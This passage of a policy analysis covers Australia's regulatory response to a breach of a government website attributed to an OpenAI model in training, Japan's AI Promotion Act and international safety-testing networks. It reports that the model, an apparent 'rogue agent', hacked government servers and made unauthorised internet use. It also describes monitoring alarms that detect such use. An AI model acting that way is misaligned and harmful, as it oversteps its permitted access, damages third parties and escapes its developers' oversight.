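No published agreement required OpenAI to report the breach sooner, and signing the same memorandum as Anthropic would not have changed that. A briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said the breach had no regulatory implications, so officials do not seem to have thought a reporting rule applied.

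The government lost time too. A duty to report could have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay, but not the nine days it then took for the news to reach the AI Safety Institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the institute studies autonomous agents, among other systems. Yet Gallagher's office did not ask until 19 September whether Services Australia had contacted the institute. The agency's security chief replied that the agency had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem.

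### From an apology to a draft policy

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling those affected, but had learned it was better to share partial information early. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

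Kwon said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that this had let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, but it is one case and the practice is voluntary. Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

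The committee wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October to recommend placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted Australia to require companies that train models there to show new ones to the security agencies early (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). The condition would give Australia leverage, but only over companies that want to train there. A developer could avoid it by training in another country and still sell the model to Australians.

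The government's announcement of 10 November is broader because it covers every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government of incidents "rapidly". They would also have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has yet to define a frontier company or a reportable incident, set the penalties, or decide what an evaluation would involve.

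Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a new regulator would enforce the duties and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people would come from. That is a fair question, since the institute appointed its head only mid-year.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm (Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Another was to explore limits on how authorities may use what companies tell them about incidents. Such limits would encourage companies to report incidents, but the offence would discourage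 it, since a company that fears prosecution has less reason to report a breach nobody else has noticed.

To reconcile them, the committee's final report proposes that regulators could not base penalties on what a company had to disclose, but could still investigate independently and punish what they found (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). This might have little effect in a case like Medicare, where the company holds most of the evidence.

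Australia was already moving towards legislation when its government learned of the breach. Albanese had announced national AI standards in July and expected to introduce a bill in early 2027, Information Age reported. His industry minister, Tim Ayres, presented those standards largely as a way to secure AI investment on Australia's terms. The mandatory safety duties came after the breach. Until parliament passes them, Australia depends on what companies choose to share.

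### Japan's law without penalties

Japan legislated earlier but asked less of companies. Its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Act set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and called for a basic plan, which the cabinet approved that December. The Act directs businesses to cooperate with the government's AI measures, and it lets officials study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance. But it sets no fines and gives officials no power to demand a model for testing.

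The Japan AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, also needs developers' consent to test their models. Its early work included guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. In October 2025, when Anthropic opened its Tokyo office, it signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute that covers work on evaluation methods. Because Anthropic's partner in Japan is the testing body itself, the agreement is a better starting point for technical work than the one in Australia, where its partner was a government department with many economic aims. The Japanese agreement still gives the institute no right to access a model.

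### Sharing the work of testing

Australia and Japan are founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other founders were Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, though Australian documents still use the old name.

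The network's first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. A later exercise compared how well two models resisted harmful requests in ten languages, including Japanese. A third, in 2025, tested agents. The first two exercises used models with public weights, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. Those two exercises helped members compare methods and look for weaknesses that tests in English would miss, but did not give them early access to a closed model.

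Agreements between individual institutes might come closer to that. Australia signed one with Canada on 5 March 2026 and one with Britain on 25 May. The British agreement covers sharing information on emerging capabilities and risks, and on the best ways to test AI systems. The British institute has also shared test results before, passing its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its American counterpart in 2024. Receiving such findings would be much cheaper for Australia than repeating the tests.

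The Australian committee would build this into law. It wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, but suggests that companies training abroad could meet the requirement through the network of institutes. A developer might be tested thoroughly once, in Britain or the United States, instead of separately in every country. The Australian regulator would have to rely on tests it could not order, and on partners that may be bound to keep a developer's secrets. Britain's access also proved unreliable when the White House reportedly intervened in September.

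Pooling evaluations would have done little about the Medicare breach, which happened during a developer's own training and evaluation work. A foreign institute could have tested the finished model without learning what an earlier version had done to an Australian server. For incidents like this, a legal duty to report would help Australia more than a share in someone else's evaluation, provided the developer notices them.
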